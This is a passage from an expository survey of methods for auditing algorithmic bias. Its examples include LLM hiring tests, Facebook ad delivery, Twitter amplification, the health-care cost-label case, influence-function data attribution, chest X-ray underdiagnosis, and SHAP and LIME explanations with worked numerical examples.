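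The layout of the test mattered about as much as anything in the applications. When the models ranked four candidates, the one listed first gained 0.11 of a place, which is comparable to or larger than any demographic effect in the rankings. When the four applications were identical except for names that signalled race, the models ranked them equal every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the equal rankings may not show fairness. The models saw all the versions together, unlike the employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study. When asked afterwards what such requests were for, the models usually said they were tests of bias.

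Results also change from one generation of models to the next. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports a paired-résumé test of fourteen models, in which GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Models released from 2024 onwards showed either no gender gap or a preference for women, of up to 5.80 points, and either no racial gap or a preference for Black applicants. Developers may have trained the later models to avoid discrimination and overcorrected, or the training text may have changed. The test cannot distinguish these explanations, because the same résumés and names would give the same results in either case.

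### Taking Facebook's ad delivery apart from outside

With enough ingenuity, an outsider can learn more than which features are influential. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) spent about $8,500 on Facebook ads to find out why some ads reached mostly men or mostly White people when the advertiser had asked for a broad audience. Facebook holds an auction each time it has space for an ad, and combines the advertisers' bids with its own estimate of how relevant each ad is to the user. A lopsided audience could therefore come from the advertiser's targeting, competition with other advertisers, users' reactions or Facebook's relevance estimate.

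The researchers ruled out the first explanation by requesting equivalent audiences for all the ads they compared. Then they ran one ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The share of men in the audience fell from over 55% at the lowest budgets to under 45% at the highest, which fits the theory that women cost more to reach. Because competition affects who sees an ad, they kept the budget constant and ran the ads at the same time in the remaining experiments.

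Under those conditions, the audience for a bodybuilding ad was more than 75% male, and the audience for a cosmetics ad was more than 90% female. When the researchers reduced both ads to a web link and a blank image, the audiences were 48% and 40% male, respectively. Restoring the headline and text made little difference, but restoring the picture brought back nearly all of the skew.

The remaining possible causes were users' reactions and Facebook's estimate. The researchers swapped the pictures of two ads that had been running for six and a half hours. Within an hour the audiences had swapped too, although men and women were still clicking at about the same rates. For a more decisive test, the researchers took five pictures stereotypically of interest to men and five stereotypically of interest to women, and made them 98% transparent. People saw a blank white square, but the file still contained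 the picture. The researchers targeted these ads at all adult US users. The "male" squares reached an audience about 60% male and the "female" squares one about 45% male, much the same as the visible pictures. Users could not have reacted to a difference they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have been classifying the images.

This identifies part of the mechanism, and the researchers needed only an advertiser's account to find it. They could not determine how the classifier worked, how Facebook weighed pictures against text, or how the system had come to associate certain pictures with men. That association might have come from years of users' clicks or from something else.

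When Facebook's system delivered job ads, the ads for lumber workers reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% White in the most extreme case. Ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female, and ads for taxi drivers reached one that was 75% Black. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) found a gender skew on Facebook, though not on LinkedIn, even after accounting for differences in qualifications, which a company might cite to explain such a skew. Facebook's owner, Meta, later changed its delivery system to reduce these skews.

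### Political amplification on Twitter

For *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), Huszár, Belli and colleagues had far more data and Twitter's cooperation, but they learned less about the cause of their results. When Twitter introduced a personalised feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the old feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The researchers compared this group with a sample of users who had the personalised feed. They defined amplification as the extra reach that posts had in the personalised feed, so 0% means equal reach and 100% means double.

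"Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter" examined posts by legislators in seven countries from April to August 2020. In six of the countries, personalisation amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Germany there was no significant difference. Party made no significant difference to the amplification of individual politicians. This is compatible with the differences between parties because members of a party reach overlapping audiences.

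The size of the effect is approximate because users on the old feed still saw posts that others had discovered through personalisation and shared, and because Twitter had used comparisons between the two groups to tune its algorithm. The cause is harder to identify, because the experiment turned the entire ranking system on or off. Ali and colleagues had changed only the picture, so they could attribute their result to it. Huszár and colleagues suggest that parties may use Twitter differently, but leave the mechanism to later research.

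In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) compared the personalised and chronological feeds of 806 US users in February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter. Right-leaning accounts again gained from personalisation. However, accounts also gained if they posted agitating material or if Musk had replied to or reposted them, and both were more common among right-leaning accounts. Once the researchers adjusted for these and other characteristics, right-leaning accounts did no better than politically neutral ones.

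Left-leaning accounts still did worse than neutral ones after the adjustment, so rewards for provocation and closeness to Musk don't fully explain the results. The analysis is also observational. Nobody assigned Musk's attention at random, and he may have noticed accounts that were already growing. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (Grabowicz, 2025), a study of posts by 436 German politicians, had similar limits. It attributed the prominence of parties at both ends of the spectrum partly to likes and reposts and partly to "unknown factors related to party affiliation".

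*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on X, formerly Twitter. The researchers opened 1,120 accounts just after the 2024 US election and had a language model operate them according to 14 written personas. The model used the same instructions to choose what to like and whom to follow for all accounts with the same persona, but some of these accounts displayed a different age, gender or location. This separated the effect of the displayed traits from the effect of behavior, which is impossible with real users because older people also behave differently from younger ones.

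Right-leaning posts made up a 23% larger share of the personalised feed than of the chronological one, while the share of left-leaning posts did not change significantly. The increase was about the same for left-leaning and right-leaning personas, which is evidence against the idea that X was simply showing people what they agree with. Displayed age, gender and location had little consistent effect. Two of the 18 average effects were significant, but neither remained significant after correction. Within individual personas, significant effects were about twice as common as expected by chance, so X may respond to these details differently for different users.

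This rules out some explanations of the rightward tilt but doesn't establish one. To narrow them down further, researchers would have to vary the posts, perhaps by publishing the same message from accounts with different politics, much as Ali and colleagues swapped pictures.

### Features that go together

A matched pair is informative only if the altered case resembles one the system might receive. Arcuschin and colleagues' procedure once produced an applicant named Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation. Such people exist, but a model's response to an unusual combination may not reveal much about how it treats Hindus in general. Vohra and Ravikiran point out that names suggest social class as well as race, so changing only the name can still change both.

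A swap can also change too little. In *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, a summary of work by Briana Vecchione, Solon Barocas and Karen Levy, Balakrishnan (2022) observes that a person's race affects much else about them. If a bank's model uses postcode as a proxy for race, changing only the name on an application will have no effect, and the model will pass the test. The auditor could change the name, postcode and school together, but would then not know which of them mattered.

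Partial dependence plots, a popular tool for black-box audits, are vulnerable to both problems. To draw one for a feature, the auditor sets it to the same value $a$ for everybody, leaves each person's other features $x_i$ alone, and averages the model's outputs $f$ over all $n$ people:

$$\text{PD}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(a, x_i)$$

The auditor repeats this for other values of $a$ and plots the averages. A flat line seems to mean that the feature doesn't matter.

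Suppose 100 people apply for loans in a city with a northern and a southern district, 50 from group A and 50 from group B. Group and district are correlated, since 45 of the 50 people in A live in the north and 45 of the 50 in B live in the south. Model 1 uses only the applicant's district, while Model 2 uses both district and group.

| | Approval rate, north | Approval rate, south | Partial dependence | Average for the real applicants |
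|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, group A | 60% | 20% | 40% | 56% |
| Model 1, group B | 60% | 20% | 40% | 24% |
| Model 2, group A | 60% | 20% | 40% | 56% |
| Model 2, group B | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Both models produce a flat line at 40%. For Model 1, the line is correct in the narrow sense that the model never uses the group, but it doesn't show the 32-point gap that arises through the district. Model 2 uses the group, favouring A in the north and B in the south. These effects cancel in the plot but not for the real applicants, because the plot gives half its weight to members of A in the south, and only five such people exist.

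An auditor can partly avoid this by using an individual conditional expectation plot, which draws a separate line for each person. The lines for Model 2 would then slope in opposite directions. The lines for Model 1 would all be flat, so the auditor would have to examine the district and know who lives where.

Hansen and Loftus (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, simulated a job market in which only 23% of one gender group applied for a job, compared with 63% of the other, so the data on applicants misrepresented the people looking for work. The chance of an interview also rose with age for one gender and fell for the other, a pattern that a single plot for age would blur. They question whether any method that treats the model as a black box can support a valid audit without knowledge of the causes at work in the world. Their doubt seems right for plots that average over a whole population,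 but it is too pessimistic about experiments like the one with transparent pictures, where the researchers knew exactly what they had changed.

### The same model name a year later

Even a careful experiment describes a system only at the time of the test. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, while varying the founder's name and university. The first round, in September 2025, covered four models. A year later, three were no longer available in the same way. The fourth, a dated version of GPT-4.1, was still available under the same identifier, and Facchini sent it the same 5,400 requests again.

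Founders from elite universities received €16,950 more on average in 2025 and €12,966 more in 2026. An advantage for French names over White American ones disappeared. Together, the nine effects Facchini measured changed by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.005), whereas a repeat after five more weeks found no detectable change. No single effect changed significantly once Facchini allowed for the small number of names (36) and the number of comparisons. This is fairly good evidence that the overall pattern shifted, but weak evidence about which effects changed.

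Outputs alone could not show whether OpenAI had changed how it ran the model or had put a different one behind the identifier. The 2025 records also do not include the provider's confirmation of which model answered. Whichever happened, a fund that relied on the first audit had figures that no longer described the system it was using.

A bias can also move to another part of the decision when a model is updated. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and gave those it funded about €30,000 more than other funded founders. Its 2026 successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them about €9,000 more. An auditor who checked only the amounts paid to funded founders would have thought the bias had shrunk.

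The preference for elite universities appeared in all sixteen rounds of testing, with models from five companies. Facchini suggests that the models learned it from similar training data, which reflect investors' past enthusiasm for such degrees. This is plausible, but the audit didn't test it. Its 248,400 requests showed that the name of a university affects the models' funding decisions, but more requests of the same kind can't show how the models came to depend on it.

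## Can a bias be traced to the data, labels and training behind it?

A model's bias can sometimes be traced to its source, and in the best-known case this was done without looking inside the model. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial program that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, such programs score roughly 200 million Americans a year. The researchers traced a large racial bias to the choice of what the model should predict, then worked with the manufacturer on a correction.

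### A health-care model with the wrong target

The extra care includes dedicated nurses and more primary-care appointments. It is expensive, so hospitals try to offer it to the patients with the greatest needs. The program gives each patient a risk score. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors were supposed to consider everyone above the 55th.

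Obermeyer and colleagues had records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They found that, at the same score, Black patients were sicker than White patients, with more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

To measure the effect on who got help, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced a White patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The proportion of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. (These figures describe the make-up of the selected group. They do not mean that 46.5% of Black patients would have qualified.)

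The model did not use race as an input, and the disparity could have had several causes, such as limited data on Black patients or a missing feature. But the researchers knew that the manufacturer had trained the model to predict each patient's total medical costs for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, so they compared the scores with costs as well as with illness.

| | Black patients | White patients |
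|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile of scores | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Yearly cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Yearly cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

The score predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. Better training on the same target would not have helped, because if the health system spends $10,000 on one person and $8,200 on another who is equally ill, an accurate cost model will rank the second person lower.

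The researchers then trained three models on the hospital's own data, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Black patients as a share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
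| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

This is strong evidence that the label matters, because nothing else differed between the models. All three look reasonably accurate by ordinary standards, which is a little worrying, because a developer who compared them on accuracy alone would have had no strong reason to avoid the cost label. The 26.7% in the last row is well below the 46.5% in the simulation, probably in part because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model has to predict.

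When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams kept the features and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They obtained this result before releasing a new version, so it does not measure how many more Black patients eventually received care.

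Obermeyer and colleagues had the risk scores, the insurance data behind them, the patients' later costs and illnesses, and the training target. They did not need the model's parameters or an account of how it weighed its inputs. Someone with only the scores and the outcomes could have noticed that the scores tracked cost better than illness, and might have guessed why. Knowing the target confirmed the guess, and training new models showed that a different target would reduce the bias. The decisive information came from what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access.

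The researchers were less sure why Black patients cost less. All the patients had insurance, but poorer ones may have had trouble with transport, time off work or childcare. Distrust of doctors and discrimination by them are other possibilities. In one trial that the paper cites, Black patients accepted more preventive care when they were randomly assigned a Black doctor. The manufacturer could correct its label without knowing why costs differed, but a hospital that wanted to end the difference in treatment would need to find out.

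Doctors' judgement did not make up for the faulty scores either. Black patients were 19.2% of those who enrolled. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health in each band.

### Splitting a gap in errors into three parts

Even a model trained on the right target can make larger errors for one group. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) divides a group's average error into three parts. Noise is the error that would remain even with the best possible rule, given the available features. Bias, in the statistical sense, is the error that arises because the typical model from this training procedure differs from the best rule. Variance is the error that arises because models trained on different samples of people differ from one another.

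If we write $N$, $B$ and $V$ for these parts and number the groups 0 and 1, the gap in error is

$$\Gamma = \left|(N_0 - N_1) + (B_0 - B_1) + (V_0 - V_1)\right|$$

For example, suppose a model predicts people's yearly income in thousands of dollars, and we measure its error as the squared difference between prediction and truth. In group 1, people with a certain set of features earn 40 on average, with a variance of 100. No model can remove that part of the error without more features. If we trained the model on many different samples, its average prediction for these people would be 34, which adds (40 − 34)² = 36. The individual models' predictions would have a variance of 64. The expected error is therefore 100 + 36 + 64 = 200. The table compares this with group 0, where the model does better.

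| | Group 0 | Group 1 | Difference | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 90 | 100 | 10 | Measure additional features |
| Statistical bias | 1 | 36 | 35 | Use a more flexible type of model |
| Variance | 9 | 64 | 55 | Collect more training examples, especially from group 1 |
| Total | 100 | 200 | 100 | |

More data could remove just over half of this gap. A more flexible model might remove another third, though flexible models usually have higher variance, so the developer may need more data as well. (For yes-or-no decisions the same three terms appear with weights, since a chance deviation from a wrong typical answer can make a prediction right.)

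If the noise differs between groups, no model can equalise their errors without new information or deliberately making predictions less accurate for someone. Chen and colleagues argue that many fairness methods reduce accuracy in this way, and that developers should first check whether data collection would help. Checking first seems especially sensible in medicine, where making predictions worse for one group of patients is hard to justify.

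The difficulty is in measuring the terms. A developer can estimate variance by training the model repeatedly on different subsets of the data. To estimate noise or statistical bias, she needs to know how well the best possible rule would do, and *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that this rule is typically unavailable. Chen and colleagues partly get around the problem by fitting a curve to the error as the number of training examples, $n$, grows:

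$$\text{error}(n) \approx \alpha n^{-\beta} + \delta$$

The first term shrinks as data accumulate. The constant $\delta$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. If the curves for two groups flatten at different levels, more examples will not close the gap.

They tried this on the census income dataset that Ceccon and colleagues later damaged. A standard model missed 38.8% of high-earning men and 44.8% of high-earning women. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap between such rates by 40%, but the fitted curves suggested that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data. The gap was much wider among executives and managers, where the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men, than in other occupations, where it missed 54.3% and 46.1%. The researchers suggest that the features may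 predict managers' pay better for men than for women, in which case recording more detailed job categories could help.

In a second test, a model predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients at a Boston hospital. Black and Hispanic patients died at similar rates, 10.9% and 10.3%, but the model's error rates for them were very different. More data reduced some of the gaps between ethnic groups. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across groups, so the hospital at least knows where to look for missing information.

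All of this assumes that the recorded label is correct, and Chen and colleagues say they don't address historical bias in labels. If someone had applied their method to the health-care model with cost as the outcome, it would probably have missed the problem. More claims records would have made the model better at predicting cost, which was the wrong outcome to predict.

The census data may have a label problem too. According to *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging* (Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), the dataset records household income for married people and includes more married men than married women. A model trained on this data would learn to overestimate married men's incomes.

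### Searching for the responsible training examples

Pradhan and colleagues built a system called Gopher to find faults of this kind. It looks for groups of training examples that have a large effect on a model's bias. For a subset $S$ of the training data, they define its responsibility as

$$R(S) = \frac{F(\text{original model}) - F(\text{model trained without } S)}{F(\text{original model})}$$

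where $F$ is some measure of disparity, such as the difference in approval rates. If the difference is 10 percentage points and falls to 4 when we retrain without $S$, the responsibility of $S$ is 0.6. Gopher divides this by the proportion of the data in $S$, so it prefers small subsets with large effects.

Gopher searches only subsets that a short description can pick out, such as "women aged 45 or over", because a list of 50 influential loan applicants would not tell a developer much. It begins with single conditions and drops any that cover too little of the data, usually less than 5%. It then joins pairs of conditions and keeps a longer description only if the resulting subset has more responsibility than either of the two it came from. Finally, it removes results that overlap heavily with better ones.

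There may still be thousands of candidates, and retraining the model for each would take too long. Gopher instead estimates the effect of removing examples with influence functions, a technique from statistics. Training looks for parameter values at which the pulls of all the examples balance. If we remove an example $z$, its pull disappears and the parameters $\theta$ shift until the rest balance again. The shift is approximately

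$$\Delta\theta \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla L(z,\theta)$$

Here $\nabla L(z,\theta)$ describes how the model's error on $z$ changes with each parameter, and $H$ describes how steeply the total error rises when the parameters move.

A small example shows how accurate the formula is. Suppose the "model" is the average of 2, 4, 6 and 12, which is 6. The formula predicts that removing the 12 will lower the average by 6/4, to 4.5, but it actually falls to 4. If we remove both the 6 and the 12, the formula still predicts 4.5, but the true average is 3. The error would be negligible if we removed one example out of thousands, but it grows when we remove a large share of the data. Gopher uses a more elaborate version that accounts for interactions among the removed examples.

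Pradhan and colleagues tested Gopher on German records of 1,000 bank customers. A model trained on these records favoured applicants aged 45 and over. Gopher took 18 seconds to find its top three explanations, each a subset of the training data. The researchers then retrained the model without each subset to check its real effect on the bias. Removing women aged 45 and over, who made up 5% of the training data, reduced the bias by 55.2%. Removing men of the same age who had repaid all their credit on time, who made up 6.25%, reduced it by 35.8%.

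Gopher can also look for changes to the records that would reduce the bias. For the older women, the best change it found was to relabel them as men under 45, which reduced the bias by 42%. The change works because it attaches good credit ratings to younger people, which weakens the link between age and creditworthiness in the data. It is not evidence that the bank recorded these customers' age or sex wrongly.

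The example shows a weakness in how Pradhan and colleagues define a root cause. A subset qualifies if removing it lowers the measured bias without reversing it, even if its records are correct. The influential subsets they inspected contained older people whom the data mostly listed as good credit risks. The bank may have rated these customers too generously, in which case it should correct the ratings, or they may have been reliable borrowers, in which case deleting their records would remove a real difference from the training data. Gopher's results are the same either way, so someone still has to check the records against another source, as Obermeyer and colleagues checked costs against diagnoses. Pradhan and colleagues also describe the subsets as data that may contain errors and need attention, which is fairer than calling them a "root cause".

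Gopher's preference for small subsets can also make it miss a large one that accounts for much of the bias. In the census data, removing all married people, about 47% of the records, eliminated almost all the bias, which fits the household income explanation well. But Gopher did not list this subset among its top results for a neural network (a model made of many simple connected units), and removing the best subset it listed reduced the bias by only 12%. The researchers attribute the omission to the scoring rule, but poor estimates may have contributed, since the influence functions greatly understated the effects for this network.

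Such methods are easier to judge when researchers have planted the fault themselves. Pradhan and colleagues added misleading examples to the training data. A standard tool for spotting unusual records found none of them, while the two most influential clusters of examples contained almost 70% of them. *AIM* (2024) tested a different method by drawing two groups from the same distribution and adding discrimination against one. The method identified the altered examples with 97.0% to 99.8% accuracy. Real prejudice in old records is unlikely to be as easy to separate from the rest of the data.

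Later work has extended the approach to other models and other kinds of unfairness. Influence functions require an error measure that changes smoothly with the parameters, which rules out random forests, models that combine many decision trees. *Explaining Fairness Violations using Machine Unlearning* (Surve and Pradhan, 2025) instead uses techniques that remove the effect of particular examples from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) examines the group for which a model is least accurate. In several datasets, a small number of training examples accounted for a disproportionate share of that group's errors. On one task with photographs of faces, removing such examples improved the group's accuracy more than balancing the group sizes, which discarded 2.4 times as many examples.

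*Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (Kim, Mitchell and Wang, 2026) describes a method for testing whether a model's decision, such as rejecting an applicant, would have been different if a few of the training labels had been different. Trying every combination is impractical, because with 10,000 training examples there are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose ten labels to change. The method therefore ranks the examples by two rough measures: how much each label would matter in a simpler model with an exact solution, and how similarly the network responds to the example and to the applicant. It then changes the highest-ranked labels, retrains the model and checks whether the applicant's result has changed.

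The researchers tried the method on more than 1,100 cases from seven datasets and often needed to change only a few labels. This shows that a decision depended on certain labels, but not whether those labels were biased. Even in a perfectly fair dataset, many borderline decisions would change if we altered a few past cases. Kim and colleagues let the auditor restrict the changes to labels she already suspects, such as those of people from the same group with the same outcome. This makes the result much more informative if her suspicion is sound.

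### Language models and their training text

Tracing a bias is harder for language models. The previous section described models that preferred founders from elite universities, possibly because the training text included investors' enthusiasm for such founders. Testing that explanation would require the text and a reliable way to find the passages responsible. Outsiders rarely have the text, and recent work casts some doubt on the methods for finding those passages.

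In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions find the right training examples for grammar and facts. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For each grammatical pattern, such as the agreement in "the boy hurt himself", they also trained a model on the same text without the sentences their filters identified as containing the pattern. If only the model trained on the full text learned the pattern, the removed sentences were presumably the reason, and the researchers could check whether influence functions pointed to them.

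The results varied widely. For one pattern, up to 86% of the ten most influential sentences contained the pattern. For reflexive words such as "himself", at most 30% did, although a simple keyword search found relevant sentences every time. Many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy".

The methods did worse on facts. For a model trained on Wikipedia, at most 26% of the ten sentences they ranked highest mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. Removing the sentences that mentioned both parts, and some that mentioned only one, lowered accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%, on facts the model had had a chance to learn. The model apparently learned much of what it needed from less direct evidence.

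Sindlinger and colleagues did not study bias, and their models were tiny by current standards. Still, an association between universities and merit is probably spread over many documents, most of which never state it. If influence functions have trouble tracing a fact as simple as the capital of France, we shouldn't expect them to produce a short list of texts behind a preference for elite universities. The researchers also warn that mistaken attributions could lead developers to remove the wrong data.

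Better methods may be on the way. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes one that trains the model further in two opposite directions and compares the resulting errors on the training examples. Its estimates agreed well with the effects in models retrained from scratch. But different methods can disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that any single method may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever one supports a preferred claim. A company accused of using prejudiced text would have a motive to do this.

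### The dispute over chest X-rays

Researchers have spent years trying to explain why models that read chest X-rays miss illness more often in some groups of patients. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained models on large public collections of chest X-rays and counted how often they reported "no finding" for patients labelled as ill. In a collection from a Boston hospital, this happened more often to women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for those with low incomes.

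In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) objected that faults in the datasets could produce the same result. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and it may have made more mistakes for some groups than for others. Suppose the data list 500 Black and 500 White patients as ill, but 50 of the Black patients and 10 of the White patients are actually healthy. A perfect model would report "no finding" for those 60 people, so the test would record underdiagnosis rates of 10% for Black patients and 2% for White patients, even though the model had missed nobody who was ill.

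The groups also differed in age and in how common each disease was, which can shift error rates when a model applies one cut-off to everyone. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, adjusted the test sets for these differences. The disparities became smaller but did not disappear, so the differences explained only part of them.

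One suspicion was that the models recognised patients' race and used it as a shortcut. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that models can learn to identify self-reported race from chest X-rays, with scores between 0.91 and 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing. None of the explanations the researchers tested came close to accounting for this. Body mass index alone gave a score of 0.55, and breast density and the pattern of diseases each gave 0.61. The models still worked on images so heavily filtered that a person couldn't tell they were X-rays. The study didn't show that a model trained to detect disease would use race.

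*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays and mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias* (Lotter, 2024) found that technical settings used in taking and processing the images, such as the contrast range and how much of the body is in the frame, affected the models' predictions of race. This partly reflected differences in those settings between racial groups in the original datasets. When Lotter adjusted the disease models for differences in how the images had been taken, without using anyone's race, the underdiagnosis gap shrank.

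Lotter's correction for image acquisition reduced the gap, which is good evidence that acquisition contributed to it. The evidence is less conclusive than in the health-care case, where the researchers knew the training target and could replace it. The correction didn't eliminate the gap, and Lotter acknowledges that many other factors probably play a part. It also doesn't settle the argument about the labels. To settle that, radiologists would have to reread a large number of scans without knowing the patients' race.

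## Do explanation tools applied to a trained model reveal why it is biased?

Explanation tools can reveal part of how a bias works, because they estimate which inputs a model relies on. They don't show how the model came to rely on those inputs, and they can miss a bias that works through a proxy. They are attractive because they require only the finished model, and sometimes only the ability to query it.

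In *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, Baker and Xiang (2023) imagine a model that refuses someone a home loan. They argue that if LIME or SHAP, two popular explanation tools, shows that the applicant's gender contributed most to the refusal, the model has a clear bias that its developers must correct. That seems right, but it is harder to know what to conclude if the tool gives gender a small weight.

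### How LIME and SHAP work

Both tools produce a post hoc explanation of a single decision, in the form of a number for each feature. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. It takes an applicant $x$, makes many altered copies, and has the model $f$ score each one. It then fits a much simpler model $g$, usually a weighted sum of the features, to those scores. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, write this as

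$$\arg\min_{g}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-d(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

The first term measures how far $g$ is from $f$ on the altered copies, and the second penalises complicated versions of $g$. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ makes a copy $z$ count for less the further it is from the applicant. If $\sigma$ is 1, a copy at distance 1 has a weight of 0.37 and a copy at distance 2 has a weight of 0.02. The explanation is the list of feature weights in $g$, and it applies only to people much like the applicant. Popoola and Sheppard warn that these explanations tend to be less accurate for members of minority groups, whose features often fall where there is little data.

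SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Suppose we learn an applicant's features one at a time and update our estimate of the score after each. A feature's Shapley value is the average change when we learn it, over all the orders in which we could learn the features:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\left[v_{S \cup \{j\}}(x) - v_S(x)\right]$$

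Here $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is the set of features whose values we already know, and $v_S(x)$ is the expected score given those values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $j$.

For example, suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. In A, 450 live in the northern district and 50 in the southern one, and in B the numbers are reversed. In every group and district, half of the applicants have high incomes. The model starts everyone at 45 points. It adds 12 for a high income, 12 for living in the north, and another 12 for applicants with both. It also receives each applicant's group but gives no points for it. The bank approves scores above 60.

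The average score is 60. An applicant from B with a high income who lives in the south scores 57, so the bank refuses her. The explanation has to account for the 3 points between her score and the average. If we learn her income first, the expected score rises to 69, since people with high incomes score 81 in the north and 57 in the south. Learning her district then lowers it by 12. If we learn her district first, the expected score falls by 9, to 51, and learning her income then raises it by 6. The table gives the change for each feature in all six orders.

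| Order in which we learn the features | Income | District | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, district, group | +9 | −12 | 0 |
| Income, group, district | +9 | −12 | 0 |
| Group, income, district | +9 | −12 | 0 |
| District, income, group | +6 | −9 | 0 |
| District, group, income | +6 | −9 | 0 |
| Group, district, income | +6 | −9 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **+7.5** | **−10.5** | **0** |

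### When the weight on race is zero

Changing only the group never changes the score, so the group's value is 0 for every applicant, and LIME would also give it a weight of about zero. But the bank approves 45% of the 500 people in A and 5% of the 500 in B. Like a flat partial dependence plot, the zero correctly shows that the model doesn't use the group, but it doesn't show that race has no influence on who gets a loan.

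The zero for group also depends on how unknown features are filled in. The table draws them from all applicants, as common SHAP software does, so learning that the applicant belongs to B doesn't change our guess about where she lives. We could instead average over applicants who share the features we know. Since 90% of B lives in the south, learning her group would then lower the expected score from 60 to 52.8. Repeating the calculation gives +7.1 for income, −6.1 for district and −4 for group. The applicant and the model haven't changed, but her group now accounts for more than the whole shortfall of 3 points. Both results are correct, but they answer different questions, so an auditor has to know which calculation the software uses. Ferrara notes more generally that the same output can have several explanations, which may disagree.

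An auditor who knows everyone's group can learn more from the first version. The average SHAP value for district is +7.2 in group A and −7.2 in group B, a difference of 14.4 points, which equals the gap between the groups' average scores. SHAP therefore identifies the mechanism in this case, though not its origin. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proposes a similar measure that covers how all the features relate to the protected attribute.

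Something similar may happen with real data. *FairLint-DL* (2026) describes a tool that trains its own neural network on a developer's dataset and looks for bias in it. On the census income data, race had an average SHAP importance of 0.010, but the selection-rate ratio between racial groups was 0.564. The paper attributes this to proxies for race. That is plausible, but the ratio could also be low because the recorded incomes differ between groups. A developer's own model might also behave differently from the tool's.

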